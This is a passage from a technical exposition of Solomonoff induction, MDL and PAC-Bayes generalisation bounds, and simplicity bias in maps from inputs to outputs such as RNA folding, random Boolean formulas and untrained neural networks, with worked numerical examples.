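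The simplest case is a μ that predicts one particular sequence with certainty. Then μ(x) = 1 for every beginning x of that sequence, so M(x) never falls below w(μ). Let p1, p2, p3 and so on be the probabilities that the learner gave to the symbols that actually came. Their product is at least M(x), and therefore at least w(μ). Since 1 - p is never more than -ln p,

(1 - p1) + (1 - p2) + ... + (1 - pn) ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

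The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the total error stays finite however long the sequence is. If w(μ) is 2^-100, the total is at most 69.3. The learner can give the correct symbol a probability of one half or less no more than 100 times, because each time at least halves the product.

When μ is itself probabilistic, the learner should match μ's probabilities. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives the general form of Solomonoff's result. The squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one, summed over all possible symbols and all steps, has an expected total of at most ln(1/w(μ)).

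The proof has three steps:

- At any one step, the sum of squared differences is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one.
- Over n steps, these logarithms add up to the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x), where x is the whole string observed.
- That ratio is never more than 1/w(μ).

With a weight of 2^-100, the learner's probability for a symbol is off by more than 0.1 an average of at most about 6,930 times. The bound does not limit when these errors occur, and some may come very late.

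The theorem assumes that μ is among the hypotheses and that its sequences never end. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang applies the theorem to all hypotheses whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. He points out that the guarantee holds even if an adversary chose the true program to make prediction hard.

The term ln(1/w(μ)) is 0.693 times the frequency complexity of μ with frequency weights, and 0.693 times its description length with weights of 2^-K. When both measures use the same machine and encodings, frequency complexity is never larger than description length, so frequency weights give an equal or better bound. Among priors that can be approximated from below, description-length weights still give the best bound up to a constant, because by the coding theorem no such prior can give a hypothesis more than a constant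 times 2^-K.

### Why both kinds of weights predict alike

Let M be the mixture with frequency weights and N the mixture with weights 2^-K(i), where i is a hypothesis's number in a list of all hypotheses that are approximable from below. Lang proves that M(x) and N(x) differ by at most a constant factor by showing that each mixture contains the other as a component.

M is approximable from below, so it appears in the list under some number j. The sum that defines N therefore includes the term 2^-K(j) × M(x), so N(x) is at least that large. N is also approximable from below, so, after a small adjustment at the empty string, it is one of the hypotheses that M averages over. If its weight in that average is w, then M(x) is at least w × N(x) for every non-empty string x, and neither w nor 2^-K(j) depends on x.

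This result concerns the probability of a whole string, so the two mixtures can still give quite different probabilities for the next symbol at a particular step. But Solomonoff's bound applies to both, so neither can keep predicting badly. If N(x) is always at least 2^-300 times M(x), then N satisfies M's bound plus 300 × ln 2, or about 208. A constant of 300 bits therefore adds a limited amount to the bound on total error, even over an infinite sequence, though it may dominate when there is little data.

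### Trusting the shortest program

Marcus Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* studies a learner that does not average over programs. The learner replaces M(x) with 2^-Km(x), the contribution of the single shortest program whose output begins with x. Its score for a possible next symbol a is 2^-(Km(xa) - Km(x)). The score is 1 if the shortest program for xa is no longer than the one for x, and it halves with each extra bit.

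Prediction with Km, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with a given string, works very well for the symbols that actually occur. Suppose a program of s bits prints the whole sequence. As the string grows, Km can only stay the same or rise by at least one bit, and it never exceeds s. The learner therefore gives the correct symbol a score below 1 at most s times, a guarantee that averaging over programs lacks.

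However, the wrong symbol can also get a score of 1. Consider a machine that treats 3-bit inputs as follows:

- 000 prints zeros forever.
- The six inputs from 001 to 110 print 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 zeros, respectively, and then a 1.
- 111 makes the machine run the rest of its input on some ordinary universal machine.

Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. If we ignore the programs that begin with 111, there is a 3-bit program for either continuation at each of the first six steps, so the shortest-program learner has no basis for preferring 0 at any of them. The averaging learner counts the remaining programs. One of seven predicts a 1 at the first step, one of six at the second, and so on down to one of two at the sixth. The probabilities it gives to the wrong symbol over these steps add up to only about 1.6.

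Hutter's construction allows any number of bits in place of 3. With 64 bits, the shortest-program learner can make 2^64 - 2 errors on a sequence of zeros, while the averaging learner's total error is about 44. The machine is not especially contrived by the usual standard, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs if a 64-bit prefix is added.

The error cannot be much larger than this. Adding the wrong next symbol to each beginning of the true sequence gives a set of strings, none of which is the beginning of another. Their probabilities under M therefore add up to at most 1, and their values of 2^-Km add up to no more. The learner turns each value into a score by dividing it by the value for the true beginning, which is at least 2^-s, so the scores of all the wrong symbols add up to at most 2^s. Another bound is proportional to s^3, but it contains a constant that depends on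 the machine and can itself be exponentially large. An earlier paper, *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity* (Hutter, 2003), had described the learner's behaviour on wrong symbols as unclear.

The slowly growing gap that Gács found between Km(x) and -log2 M(x) does not cause these errors. In the example, 2^-Km(x) and M(x) differ by at most a constant factor along the sequence of zeros. The two averaging learners also differ by a constant factor, but each divides the probability of a string among its continuations. Scores based on 2^-Km can add up to 2, so they can produce these errors even when 2^-Km(x) is close to M(x).

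On random data, the shortest-program learner may never converge. Its scores are always powers of 2, so if the next symbol is 1 with probability 3/8, the score for 1 is always off by at least 1/8. Scaling the scores for 0 and 1 to add up to 1 does not solve the problem, because the scaled scores can only be 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, or 2/3, 4/5 and so on, never 3/8.

This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose that at every step the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/5, and the learner must choose among three bets. The first loses 1 if the symbol is 1, the second always loses 3/8, and the third loses 2/3 if the symbol is 0. The expected losses are 2/5, 3/8 and 2/5, so the second bet is best. But a learner that assigns a 1 probability 1/3 or less chooses the first bet, and one that assigns it 1/2 or more chooses the third. The shortest-program learner can't assign a probability between 1/3 and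 1/2, so it never chooses the second bet, however much data it sees.

Hutter thinks modest further assumptions about the data or the losses might be enough to prove that the method performs well. He does not claim that it fails on sequences that occur in practice.

### Trusting the best probabilistic hypothesis

A learner can avoid the restriction to powers of 2 by choosing among probabilistic hypotheses. It picks the hypothesis ν with the largest product w(ν) × ν(x), which is the same as minimising

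-log2 w(ν) - log2 ν(x)

The first term is the description length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. Poland and Hutter note that many common machine learning methods approximate this rule. One example is training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with that single network.

They prove that such a learner also converges to the true probabilities, but with a much weaker bound. In the version closest to averaging, the learner finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible continuation, compares the products, and scales them to add up to 1. The expected total of squared errors is then at most

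1/w(μ) + ln(1/w(μ))

The term 1/w(μ) is absent from Solomonoff's bound. If w(μ) is 2^-K, it equals 2^K, so the bound grows exponentially in K instead of linearly:

| Description length of the true hypothesis | Bound when averaging | Bound when choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | about 1,031 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | about 1.05 million |
| 100 bits | 69.3 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

The extra term arises because different continuations of a string can have different best hypotheses. The continuations' best products can then add up to more than the best product for the string so far, and scaling them down takes probability away from the correct symbol. The total excess over all strings is at most 1. But the effect after a string x depends on the excess relative to the best product for x, and that product may be as small as w(μ) × μ(x). Dividing the bound of 1 by w(μ) gives the term 1/w(μ).

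The exponential bound is the best possible in general, up to a constant factor. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with equal weights. One predicts 1s forever, and each of the others predicts a switch from 1s to 0s at a different step. If the true sequence is all 1s, then for 1,023 steps the best hypothesis that predicts a 1 next is no better than the best one that predicts a 0. The learner therefore gives each symbol a probability of one half at each of these steps, and its squared errors add up to about 512. The averaging learner's squared errors add up to less than 1.3.

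Choosing a single hypothesis and predicting directly with it, as most practical methods do, has a bound of the same order, 21/w(μ).

The total squared error can be large even when the individual errors are harmless. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the data come from a fair coin, and the other hypotheses are coins that land on 1 with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The total again grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, but the error at step n shrinks roughly like 1/n for a very long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. For independent data, the error always shrinks this way if the weights of the hypotheses fall off fast enough. Poland and Hutter add in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that choosing one hypothesis and averaging over all of them perform similarly for many models with continuous parameters, under suitable assumptions.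 The exponentially larger error is therefore a worst case, and a single hypothesis often predicts well enough.

### Two bounds for classifiers

A classifier assigns a label to each input. The usual guarantee for classifiers concerns new inputs drawn from the same source as the training examples. Suppose there are m independent training examples, and let e(f) be the probability that classifier f mislabels a new input. Each f has a weight w(f), fixed before anyone sees the data, and the weights sum to at most 1.

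A classifier f with error rate e(f) labels all m examples correctly with probability (1 - e(f))^m. For a given data set, let S be the sum of w(f)/(1 - e(f))^m over all classifiers that fit it. On average over data sets, each classifier contributes at most w(f) to S. The weights w(f) sum to at most 1, so the average of S is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that S exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, S is at most 20 with probability at least 95%.

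No single term of the sum can then exceed 1/δ either. Taking logarithms gives the Occam bound, which applies to every classifier that fits the data:

e(f) ≤ [ln(1/w(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

With w(f) = 2^-K(f), the first term is 0.693 × K(f). The bound therefore depends on the description length of one hypothesis.

We can instead use the whole sum. Let W be the total weight of all classifiers that fit the data, and suppose the learner draws one of them at random in proportion to its weight. The function 1/(1 - e)^m curves upwards, so its value at the average error is no more than its average value, which is at most 1/(δW). This gives a PAC-Bayes bound, named after "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian priors:

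average error ≤ [ln(1/W) + ln(1/δ)] / m

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the shortest hypothesis that fits them has 100 bits, and all the hypotheses that fit have a total weight of 2^-60. With 95% confidence, the bounds are:

| Bound | Bits | Largest error rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 100 | 7.2% | The shortest hypothesis that fits |
| PAC-Bayes | 60 | 4.5% | The average error of a random hypothesis that fits |

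A total weight of 2^-60 would require about a trillion hypotheses of 100 bits each. The coding theorem allows this because they can all be different functions that agree on the 1,000 examples. The constant that relates the two measures for a single function therefore doesn't limit the difference between 60 and 100 bits.

The PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error rate of the hypotheses in the set, not the error rate of each one. The same argument shows that at least 95% of the set, by weight, has an error rate of at most 4.8%, but the remaining 5% may do much worse. If the learner takes a weighted majority vote instead of drawing one hypothesis, the bound on the error rate doubles to 8.9%, because hypotheses with at least half the weight must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong. This is worse than the Occam bound for the shortest hypothesis.

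W, the probability that a hypothesis drawn from the prior gives all the correct labels, also connects these bounds to Solomonoff's. An averaging learner that predicted the labels one at a time would have a total surprise of -log2 W, which here is 60 bits over 1,000 examples.

### Bounds from compressing networks

The Occam bound is useless when applied directly to a neural network. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to store. Even if the network fits 50,000 examples perfectly, the bound only guarantees an error rate below about 222, and an error rate can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% would require describing the network in about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes.

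Compression can sometimes close this gap. Training can move the million weights along only 1,000 randomly chosen directions instead of adjusting each weight freely. A short random seed reproduces the directions, so the description needs only the seed, 1,000 coordinates rounded to a few bits each, and the network's layout. If all this took 4,000 bits and the network still fitted the 50,000 examples, the bound would be 5.6%. Picking the best of 16 settings for the number of directions after seeing the data adds 4 bits to the description.

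Compression usually introduces some training errors, and the bound for a classifier with errors is weaker:

e(f) ≤ training error + √([K(f) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2m)

If the same 4,000-bit network mislabelled 5% of its training examples, the bound would rise to about 22%. A shorter description lowers the bound's description-length term but tends to raise the training error, so the best bound balances the two. The bound applies to the compressed network, and the original may do better or worse.

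The machine learning researcher Sanae Lotfi and her colleagues have computed compression bounds for image classifiers and for language models. One further difficulty with language models is that their usual loss has no upper limit, and the formula for the bound requires one. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of a word). Mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing limits the loss. With 50,000 possible tokens and a 10% share, it cannot exceed about 18.9 bits per token.

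The other difficulty is that tokens in the same document are not independent. One can count each document as a single example, which makes the number of examples, m, much smaller. Or one can count tokens and use an inequality for dependent data, but the result then applies to new tokens drawn to follow contexts from the training text, not to the loss on new documents.

### Bounds from the probability of the labels

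The PAC-Bayes bound can be used without compressing a network. The weights it gives to functions can come from drawing a network's parameters at random, and W is then the probability that the random network labels every training example correctly. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis base their bounds on estimates of this probability. If the probability were 2^-2000 for 10,000 examples, the average error would be at most 13.9% with 95% confidence.

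Nobody could measure such a probability by drawing networks until one fits, so it has to be approximated. An error of 500 bits would change this bound by about 3.5 percentage points. Estimates of the volume around a trained network have the same problem. Unless the approximation is known not to make the bound too low, the result is a prediction of the error rate, not a proven limit.

### What a bound explains

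A network large enough to fit random labels can still have a good guarantee on real ones, because these bounds depend on the data as well as the network. A set of 1,000 examples with two possible labels can be labelled in 2^1000 ways. Under any prior, the weights of these labellings add up to at most 1, so a typical random labelling has a weight of about 2^-1000 or less. The PAC-Bayes bound on the error is then about 69%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Labels that follow a simple rule can have far more weight, which lowers the bound.

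The calculation assumes that such a rule fits the labels. It does not explain why real data follow simple rules or how training finds them.

A short description is enough to give a classifier a good bound, but a classifier with a long description and a poor bound can still generalise well. For example, suppose we take a simple, accurate classifier and change its answers on a long list of random inputs that almost never occur. Its description becomes much longer, which worsens the bound, but its error rate hardly changes.

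A good bound does not show that description length is the right measure of simplicity. The proof works for any weights chosen in advance, including weights based on an ordinary file format unrelated to a universal machine. The weights cannot depend on the training labels. Otherwise, one could give all the weight to whichever classifier fits the labels and get an excellent bound for a table of memorised answers.

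A bound based on frequency applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data. In practice, networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the training error. If gradient descent favoured the few bad networks among those that fit, the bound would still hold for a random draw, but the trained network could fail on most new inputs.

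## Does frequency track simplicity in machines that are not universal?

Most processes that turn random inputs into outputs cannot run arbitrary programs, and for these only one direction of the coding theorem holds, in a weaker form. An output that random inputs often produce must have a short description, but an output with a short description may still be rare.

### What remains of the coding theorem

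If a machine accepts only inputs of exactly 100 bits, every output has a description length of 100 bits, even one that half of all inputs produce and whose frequency complexity is therefore 1 bit. On a universal machine, the decoder from the coding theorem would give such an output a much shorter program. The restricted machine can't run that decoder, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

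We can instead measure frequency on the restricted machine and description length on a universal one. P(x) may then be lower than 2^-K(x), because the shortest program for x may not correspond to any input of the restricted machine. But P(x) still has an upper limit. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives it for any computable map f with a finite set of inputs of size n.

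Given f and n, a short program can run f on every input and list the outputs with their exact probabilities. It can then assign each output x a codeword of about -log2 P(x) + 1 bits, using an interval code. For example, if 4,096 of the 2^20 possible 20-bit inputs produce x, then P(x) is 2^-8 and the codeword has about 9 bits. The codeword and the short program together describe x, so

P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x | f, n) + c)

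where K(x | f, n) is the length of the shortest program for x when f and n are supplied free of charge. Describing f and n as well takes at most K(f) + K(n) more bits, up to a constant. If this is small compared with K(x), we can replace K(x | f, n) with K(x), and the limit hardly depends on the details of the map.

Since K(x) is not computable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K'(x) and let two constants absorb the errors:

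P(x) ≤ 2^(-a K'(x) - b)

This last step is an assumption that has to be tested on each kind of map. The usual estimate, K'(x), is based on Lempel-Ziv complexity, which splits a string into phrases that can't be copied whole from earlier parts of it. The string 0101010101 splits into 0, 1, and a third phrase that repeats the pattern to the end. K'(x) is the number of phrases times log2 of the string's length, averaged over the forward and backward readings. For this string, it is about 10.

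The constant a can be estimated without sampling any outputs. Dingle and colleagues expect the limit to fall to about 1/N for the most complex output, where N is the number of possible outputs. If b is 0, their default guess, then a is log2 N divided by the largest value of K'.

They expect the bound to hold, and frequency to fall with complexity, under five conditions:

- The map is simple, meaning that K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than the complexity of a typical output. Otherwise, the map itself could contain a complex pattern and print it often.
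- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can have far more inputs than others.
- There are many possible outputs, so that the unknown constants do not swamp the differences between them.
- The map is nonlinear. If each output bit is the parity of some fixed set of input bits, for example, every output that occurs at all comes from the same number of inputs.
- The map does not produce many pseudorandom outputs. The digits of π have a short program, but Lempel-Ziv complexity would rate them as complex.

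In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argue that the map from a neural network's weights to the function it computes meets these conditions.

A random matrix illustrates the first condition. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit inputs by a 32 × 32 matrix whose entries were randomly chosen to be 1 or -1, then replaced each number in the result with 1 if it was at least 0 and with 0 otherwise. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these frequent outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. Describing such a matrix takes about 1,024 bits, far more than describing a 32-bit output does. When they instead built the matrix by shifting one very regular row one place at a time, the frequent outputs were simple.

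### Tests on RNA and a noisy equation

An RNA molecule is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four kinds. The chain folds back on itself as nucleotides pair up, and the pattern of pairs is its secondary structure. Many sequences fold into the same structure, so folding is a map with far more inputs than outputs.

Dingle and colleagues drew 20,000 random sequences of 55 nucleotides and used standard software to find the lowest-energy structure for each. There are about 10^33 such sequences and roughly 10^13 structures. The sample was too small to estimate each structure's frequency by counting, so they used a separate algorithm to estimate how many sequences fold into each structure. They wrote each structure as a string of 110 bits to measure its complexity.

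The predicted value of a was 0.32, so the limit falls about ninefold for every 10-unit increase in K'. The upper edge of the data followed this slope closely. The value of b was set to 3.2 using the sampled data, but the default of 0 also gave a reasonable limit. The pattern was much less clear for sequences of around 10 nucleotides.

A sample of this kind works well for finding violations of the bound, because a violation would be a structure that is both complex and frequent. It can easily miss simple structures that are rare, and Dingle and colleagues expect many of these.

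Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, tested an equation that produces a sequence of numbers, each computed from the one before:

next x = μx(1 - x) + noise

They fixed μ and the size of the noise, drew the starting value at random between 0 and 1, and ran the equation for 25 steps. They turned each run into a 25-bit string by writing 1 for each value of at least 0.5 and 0 for each lower value. They then compared each string's frequency with its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

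Simple strings were more frequent only when the noise was moderate. With μ = 1 and no noise, the values settle towards 0 and the string soon consists only of zeros, so the strings vary little. With very strong noise, successive bits are nearly independent and all strings are about equally likely. When μ is close to 4, the equation is chaotic even without noise, and simple strings are no more frequent than complex ones.

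In three cases with moderate noise, the logarithm of the highest probability at each complexity fell with slopes of -0.27, -0.32 and -0.37. The predicted value, a = 1, would give a slope of -1 in base-2 logarithms, but Hamzi and Dingle describe the second slope as close to the prediction, which suggests that they used base-10 logarithms. If so, the predicted slope is -0.30, and the measured values of a are about 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2.

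Researchers count even a loose inverse relation between frequency and complexity as simplicity bias, whether or not the slope matches the bound's prediction. Reports of simplicity bias in other systems may therefore involve much weaker evidence than agreement with the bound. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures, financial models and neural networks among these systems. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have not yet determined which systems show the effect.

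### Simple outputs that are rare

An output can be simple and yet very improbable. If a coin lands on 1 with probability 0.9, 16 tosses give all 1s with probability about 0.19 and all 0s with probability 10^-16, even though the two strings are equally simple.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but improbable outputs in all four of the maps they examined. To measure how much these outputs weaken predictions, they drew pairs of outputs and guessed that the simpler one was more probable, choosing at random when the complexities were equal. They drew the pairs either by running the map on random inputs, which favours frequent outputs, or by choosing uniformly from the outputs they had observed.

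| Map | Correct guesses, outputs from random inputs | Correct guesses, all observed outputs equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer (a machine with a small, fixed memory) | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA structures | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Only the transducer's outputs were sampled thoroughly, so Alaskandarani and Dingle consider the other figures in the last column somewhat too high.

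They give several reasons why some strings are rarer than others of equal measured complexity. A restricted machine may have no efficient way to produce a pattern that is easy to describe. For example, they converted each time series to bits by writing 1 for values above its average and 0 for values below it. Any steadily growing series gives a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. A string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle is just as simple by their measure, but it requires one very low value among many high ones, and it was about a thousand times rarer. In three of the four maps, strings that switched more often between 0 and 1 also tended to be rarer than others of equal complexity. Finally, a crude complexity measure can give the same score to strings whose true complexities differ.

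A simple map cannot often produce a complex output, because the codeword for that output would then be too short to contain the information in it. No similar argument prevents a simple output from being rare, so these rare outputs do not contradict information theory.

However, outputs far below the limit can't account for much of the total probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) explains this by the complexity of the inputs. Suppose the inputs have n bits and the probability of x is 2^-(K(x) + d), which is d bits below the limit. Then 2^(n - K(x) - d) inputs produce x. We can describe any one of them by giving x, which takes K(x) bits, and the input's position in the list of inputs that produce x, which takes n - K(x) - d bits. The whole description takes n - d bits, apart from a constant and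 small terms.

Fewer than 2^(n-d+1) inputs have descriptions this short. Together, all outputs at least d bits below the limit therefore have a probability of at most 2^(-d+1), up to a constant factor. For d = 20, that is about two in a million. So the limit is nearly exact for most random inputs, even if it is far too high for most outputs.

Alaskandarani and Dingle regard rare simple outputs as a more serious problem for practical uses of algorithmic probability than the choice of universal machine, because they do not disappear as outputs become more complex. They recommend expecting such outputs unless there is good reason to think a system runs random programs of every kind. Being capable of universal computation is not enough, since an ordinary computer has that capability but will produce the same rare simple structures if it is used only to fold random RNA sequences.

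They also see a gap in one explanation of why neural networks generalise, which is that random networks tend to compute simple functions and the functions found in nature tend to be simple too. If some simple functions are rare in networks and others are rare in nature, the simple functions common in networks may differ from those common in nature. The explanation therefore also needs evidence that the functions common in nature are common in random networks.

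### Random formulas made of AND and OR

For formulas built from AND and OR, mathematicians have proved how a function's frequency depends on its shortest description. A formula is a tree with AND or OR at each branching point and a variable or its negation at each leaf, so n variables give 2n possible leaf labels. The size of a formula is its number of leaves, and L(f) is the size of the smallest formula for a function f. The two constant functions, always true and always false, have L = 0 by convention.

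Suppose we draw a formula uniformly from all those with m leaves in which every AND and OR has exactly two arguments. As m grows, the probability that the formula computes f approaches a limit, P(f). Lefmann and Savický proved that this limit exists and that it lies between two bounds that depend on L(f). Kozik later found how it changes with the number of variables. Broutin and Mailler (2015), in *And/Or trees*, state his result as follows: for any fixed f, as n grows, P(f) is on the order of

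1/n^(L(f)+1)

The function that is always true shows where the exponent comes from. A huge formula computes this function if it has the form x OR (NOT x) OR g, where g can be anything. The first leaf can carry any variable, but the second must carry that variable's negation, which has a probability on the order of 1/n when there are n variables. *Associative and commutative tree representations for Boolean functions* (Genitrini, Gittenberger and colleagues, 2013) shows that nearly all formulas for the function have this form when n is large, and that the function's probability is 3/(4n) plus a term on the order of 1/n^2. With 1,000 variables, that is about 0.075%.

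A particular variable x has L = 1. A huge formula can compute it in the form x OR (x AND g), which equals x whatever g is. Two leaves must be labeled x, so the probability is on the order of 1/n^2. In general, the L(f) leaves of a smallest formula must have the right labels, and one more leaf must match another so that the rest of the tree has no effect.

Parity of two variables, which is true when exactly one of them is true, has the formula

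(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y)

This has four leaves and is as small as possible, so the probability is on the order of 1/n^5. A factor of 1,000 is about 10 bits, so with 1,000 variables the frequency complexity is about 10 bits for the constant, 20 for the single variable and 50 for parity. The last two figures omit a constant that depends on the function.

Parity of more variables is rarer still. If a variable appeared at only one leaf, changing it from false to true could turn the output on or turn it off, but the same formula could never do both. In a parity function, the change does both, depending on the other variables, so every variable must appear at least twice. The parity of ten variables needs at least 20 leaves, and its probability is at most on the order of 1/n^21. An AND of ten variables needs only ten leaves, and its probability is on the order of 1/n^11. Parity has a short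 program on a universal machine, so it is another simple function that is rare on a restricted one.

Kozik's result describes what happens to one function as variables are added. The constant in it depends on the function, so it doesn't always tell us which of two functions is more frequent for a given n. The bounds of Lefmann and Savický do hold for every n from 2 upwards:

e^(-c1 L(f) log n) ≤ P(f) ≤ e^(-c2 L(f) / n^3)

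Here c1 and c2 are positive constants. The upper bound is close to 1 unless L(f) is on the order of n^3 or more. Later work replaced n^3 with n^2, and Broutin and Mailler improved the bound further using symmetry. If f depends on ten of 100 variables, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten. Each choice gives a different function with the same probability as f, so P(f) is at most about 6 × 10^-14.

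The relation between frequency and formula size also depends on how we draw the formulas. In *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (2014), Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues let AND and OR take more than two arguments and measure size by all the points of the tree, including the branching points. The exponents then change:

| Function | Probability when size counts leaves | Probability when size counts all points |
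|---|---|---|
| Always true | about 3/(4n) | does not shrink towards 0 |
| A single variable | order of 1/n^2 | order of 1/n^2 |
| Parity of two variables | order of 1/n^5 | order of 1/n^7 |

The constant functions become common because a typical large tree now has on the order of √n leaves attached directly to its root. As in the birthday problem, that many leaves give a fair chance that two of them are a variable and its negation, which makes the whole function constant.

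Other tree shapes remove the relation altogether. Suppose that every leaf is far from the root, as in a balanced tree. Let p be the probability that a random formula of some depth is true for one setting of the variables and false for another. Joining two such formulas with AND or OR changes this probability to

1/4 - (1/2 - p)^2 = p - p^2

Repeating this step drives p towards 0, so a deep formula almost always gives the same output for every setting. Broutin and Mailler prove that the probability of each of the two constant functions then approaches one half, while the probability of every other function approaches zero. The smallest formula for each function has not changed, so a function's description length in a language does not determine its frequency unless we also specify how the programs are drawn.

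### Estimating complexity from small Turing machines

The Coding Theorem Method estimates a string's description length from its frequency. Its users run all small Turing machines, count how often the string appears as an output, and take the negative logarithm of its frequency. Its developers intended it as an alternative to compression programs, which mostly detect repetition and other statistical patterns.

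A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. With n states and two symbols, the table has 2n entries. Each entry either halts the machine after writing one of two symbols, or specifies a symbol, a direction and a next state, which gives 4n + 2 options. So there are (4n + 2)^(2n) machines: 36 with one state, 10,000 with two, about 7.5 million with three, 11 billion with four and 27 trillion with five.

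*A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations* (Soler-Toscano and Zenil, 2015) turns these machines into a prefix-free set of programs. Coin tosses first choose the number of states, with probability 2^-n for n states, then whether the blank tape contains 0s or 1s, and finally the machine. The output is the contents of every cell the machine visited before halting.

This definition of the output makes the frequencies computable. A machine that prints a string of s bits uses only s cells, so with k states it can be in at most 2^s × s × k different situations. If it runs for more steps than that, it has either visited more than s cells or entered a loop. For a 12-bit string and five states, the limit is 245,760 steps.

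Soler-Toscano and Zenil calculate the frequencies for machines with up to five states. They prove that leaving out the larger machines changes the probabilities of all strings by a total of at most 1/32. This is a weak guarantee for any one rare string. If a string has a probability of one in a million, larger machines could account for nearly all of that probability without exceeding the limit, so the estimate of the string's complexity could be off by many bits.

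A more basic objection is that the method converts frequency into description length using the coding theorem, which is about universal machines. Soler-Toscano and Zenil acknowledge that a computable measure like theirs can't be universal. A rare output might therefore have a short program. A frequent output must still have one, but only up to a constant that may be too large to ignore for strings of a dozen bits.

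Using these estimates to show that simple strings are frequent would also be circular, since the method defines a string as simple if it is frequent. A test needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the same frequencies.

Soler-Toscano and Zenil answer the first objection by pointing out that researchers have used compression programs successfully, though these are not universal either. They also found that their complexity estimates correlate with the lengths of descriptions in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where people describe number sequences in words, formulas and computer code. This outside evidence avoids the circularity, but a correlation across many sequences does not show how accurate the estimate is for any one of them.

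## Are untrained neural networks biased towards simple functions?

We can also treat a neural network's weights as an input and the function it computes with them as the output. In the small networks that researchers have sampled most thoroughly, random weights produce a few simple functions far more often than any complex one. This bias depends on the network's design, and in one type of network, large weights weaken it so much that most random choices of weights produce complex functions. The experiments don't show which kind of simplicity the networks favour, because a function that is simple by one measure tends to be simple by the others.

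### From weights to functions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the threshold term, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The activation function ReLU, for example, replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network consists of layers of neurons, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. In the networks discussed here, a single neuron at the end outputs 1 if its sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

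A network's weights and threshold terms determine its answer to every input, and so determine a function. The parameter-function map takes each choice of weights and threshold terms to the function it produces. Many choices produce the same function. For instance, doubling the last neuron's weights and threshold term doubles its sum but never changes whether the sum is positive.

The weight-space frequency of a function is the probability that a network computes it when its weights are drawn at random from a stated distribution. For a network with n inputs that can each be 0 or 1, researchers measure this by drawing weights, running the untrained network on all 2^n input combinations, and recording the outputs as a truth table. They repeat this millions of times and count how often each table appears.

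### A network with seven inputs

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis introduced the term "parameter-function map" and made this measurement in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and one output neuron. A truth table for seven inputs has 128 entries, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network could compute almost all of them. The researchers drew between 10 million and 10 billion sets of weights from each of several distributions.

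In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly, and their frequencies varied by as many orders of magnitude as could be detected with that sample size. The choice of weight distribution made little difference. If all functions were equally likely, even 10 billion draws would almost certainly produce 10 billion different functions, because the draws form about 5 × 10^19 pairs and each pair would match with a probability of only 3 × 10^-39.

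When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies closely followed a version of Zipf's law. The function of rank r has a probability of

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89 r)

By this formula, the most frequent function has a probability of about 1% and the least frequent about 3 × 10^-41. The paper estimates that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude by extending the curve to all 2^128 functions. Even 10 billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion, and according to the formula, functions rarer than that make up nearly 80% of the total probability.

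Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, tested a similar extrapolation on the perceptron, which consists of a single neuron. They fitted a curve to 100 million draws of a perceptron with seven inputs and used it to predict how many functions such a perceptron can compute. The prediction was 7.63 billion, 91% of the true number. For a perceptron with five inputs, they could find every function, and the rarest ones departed from the curve.

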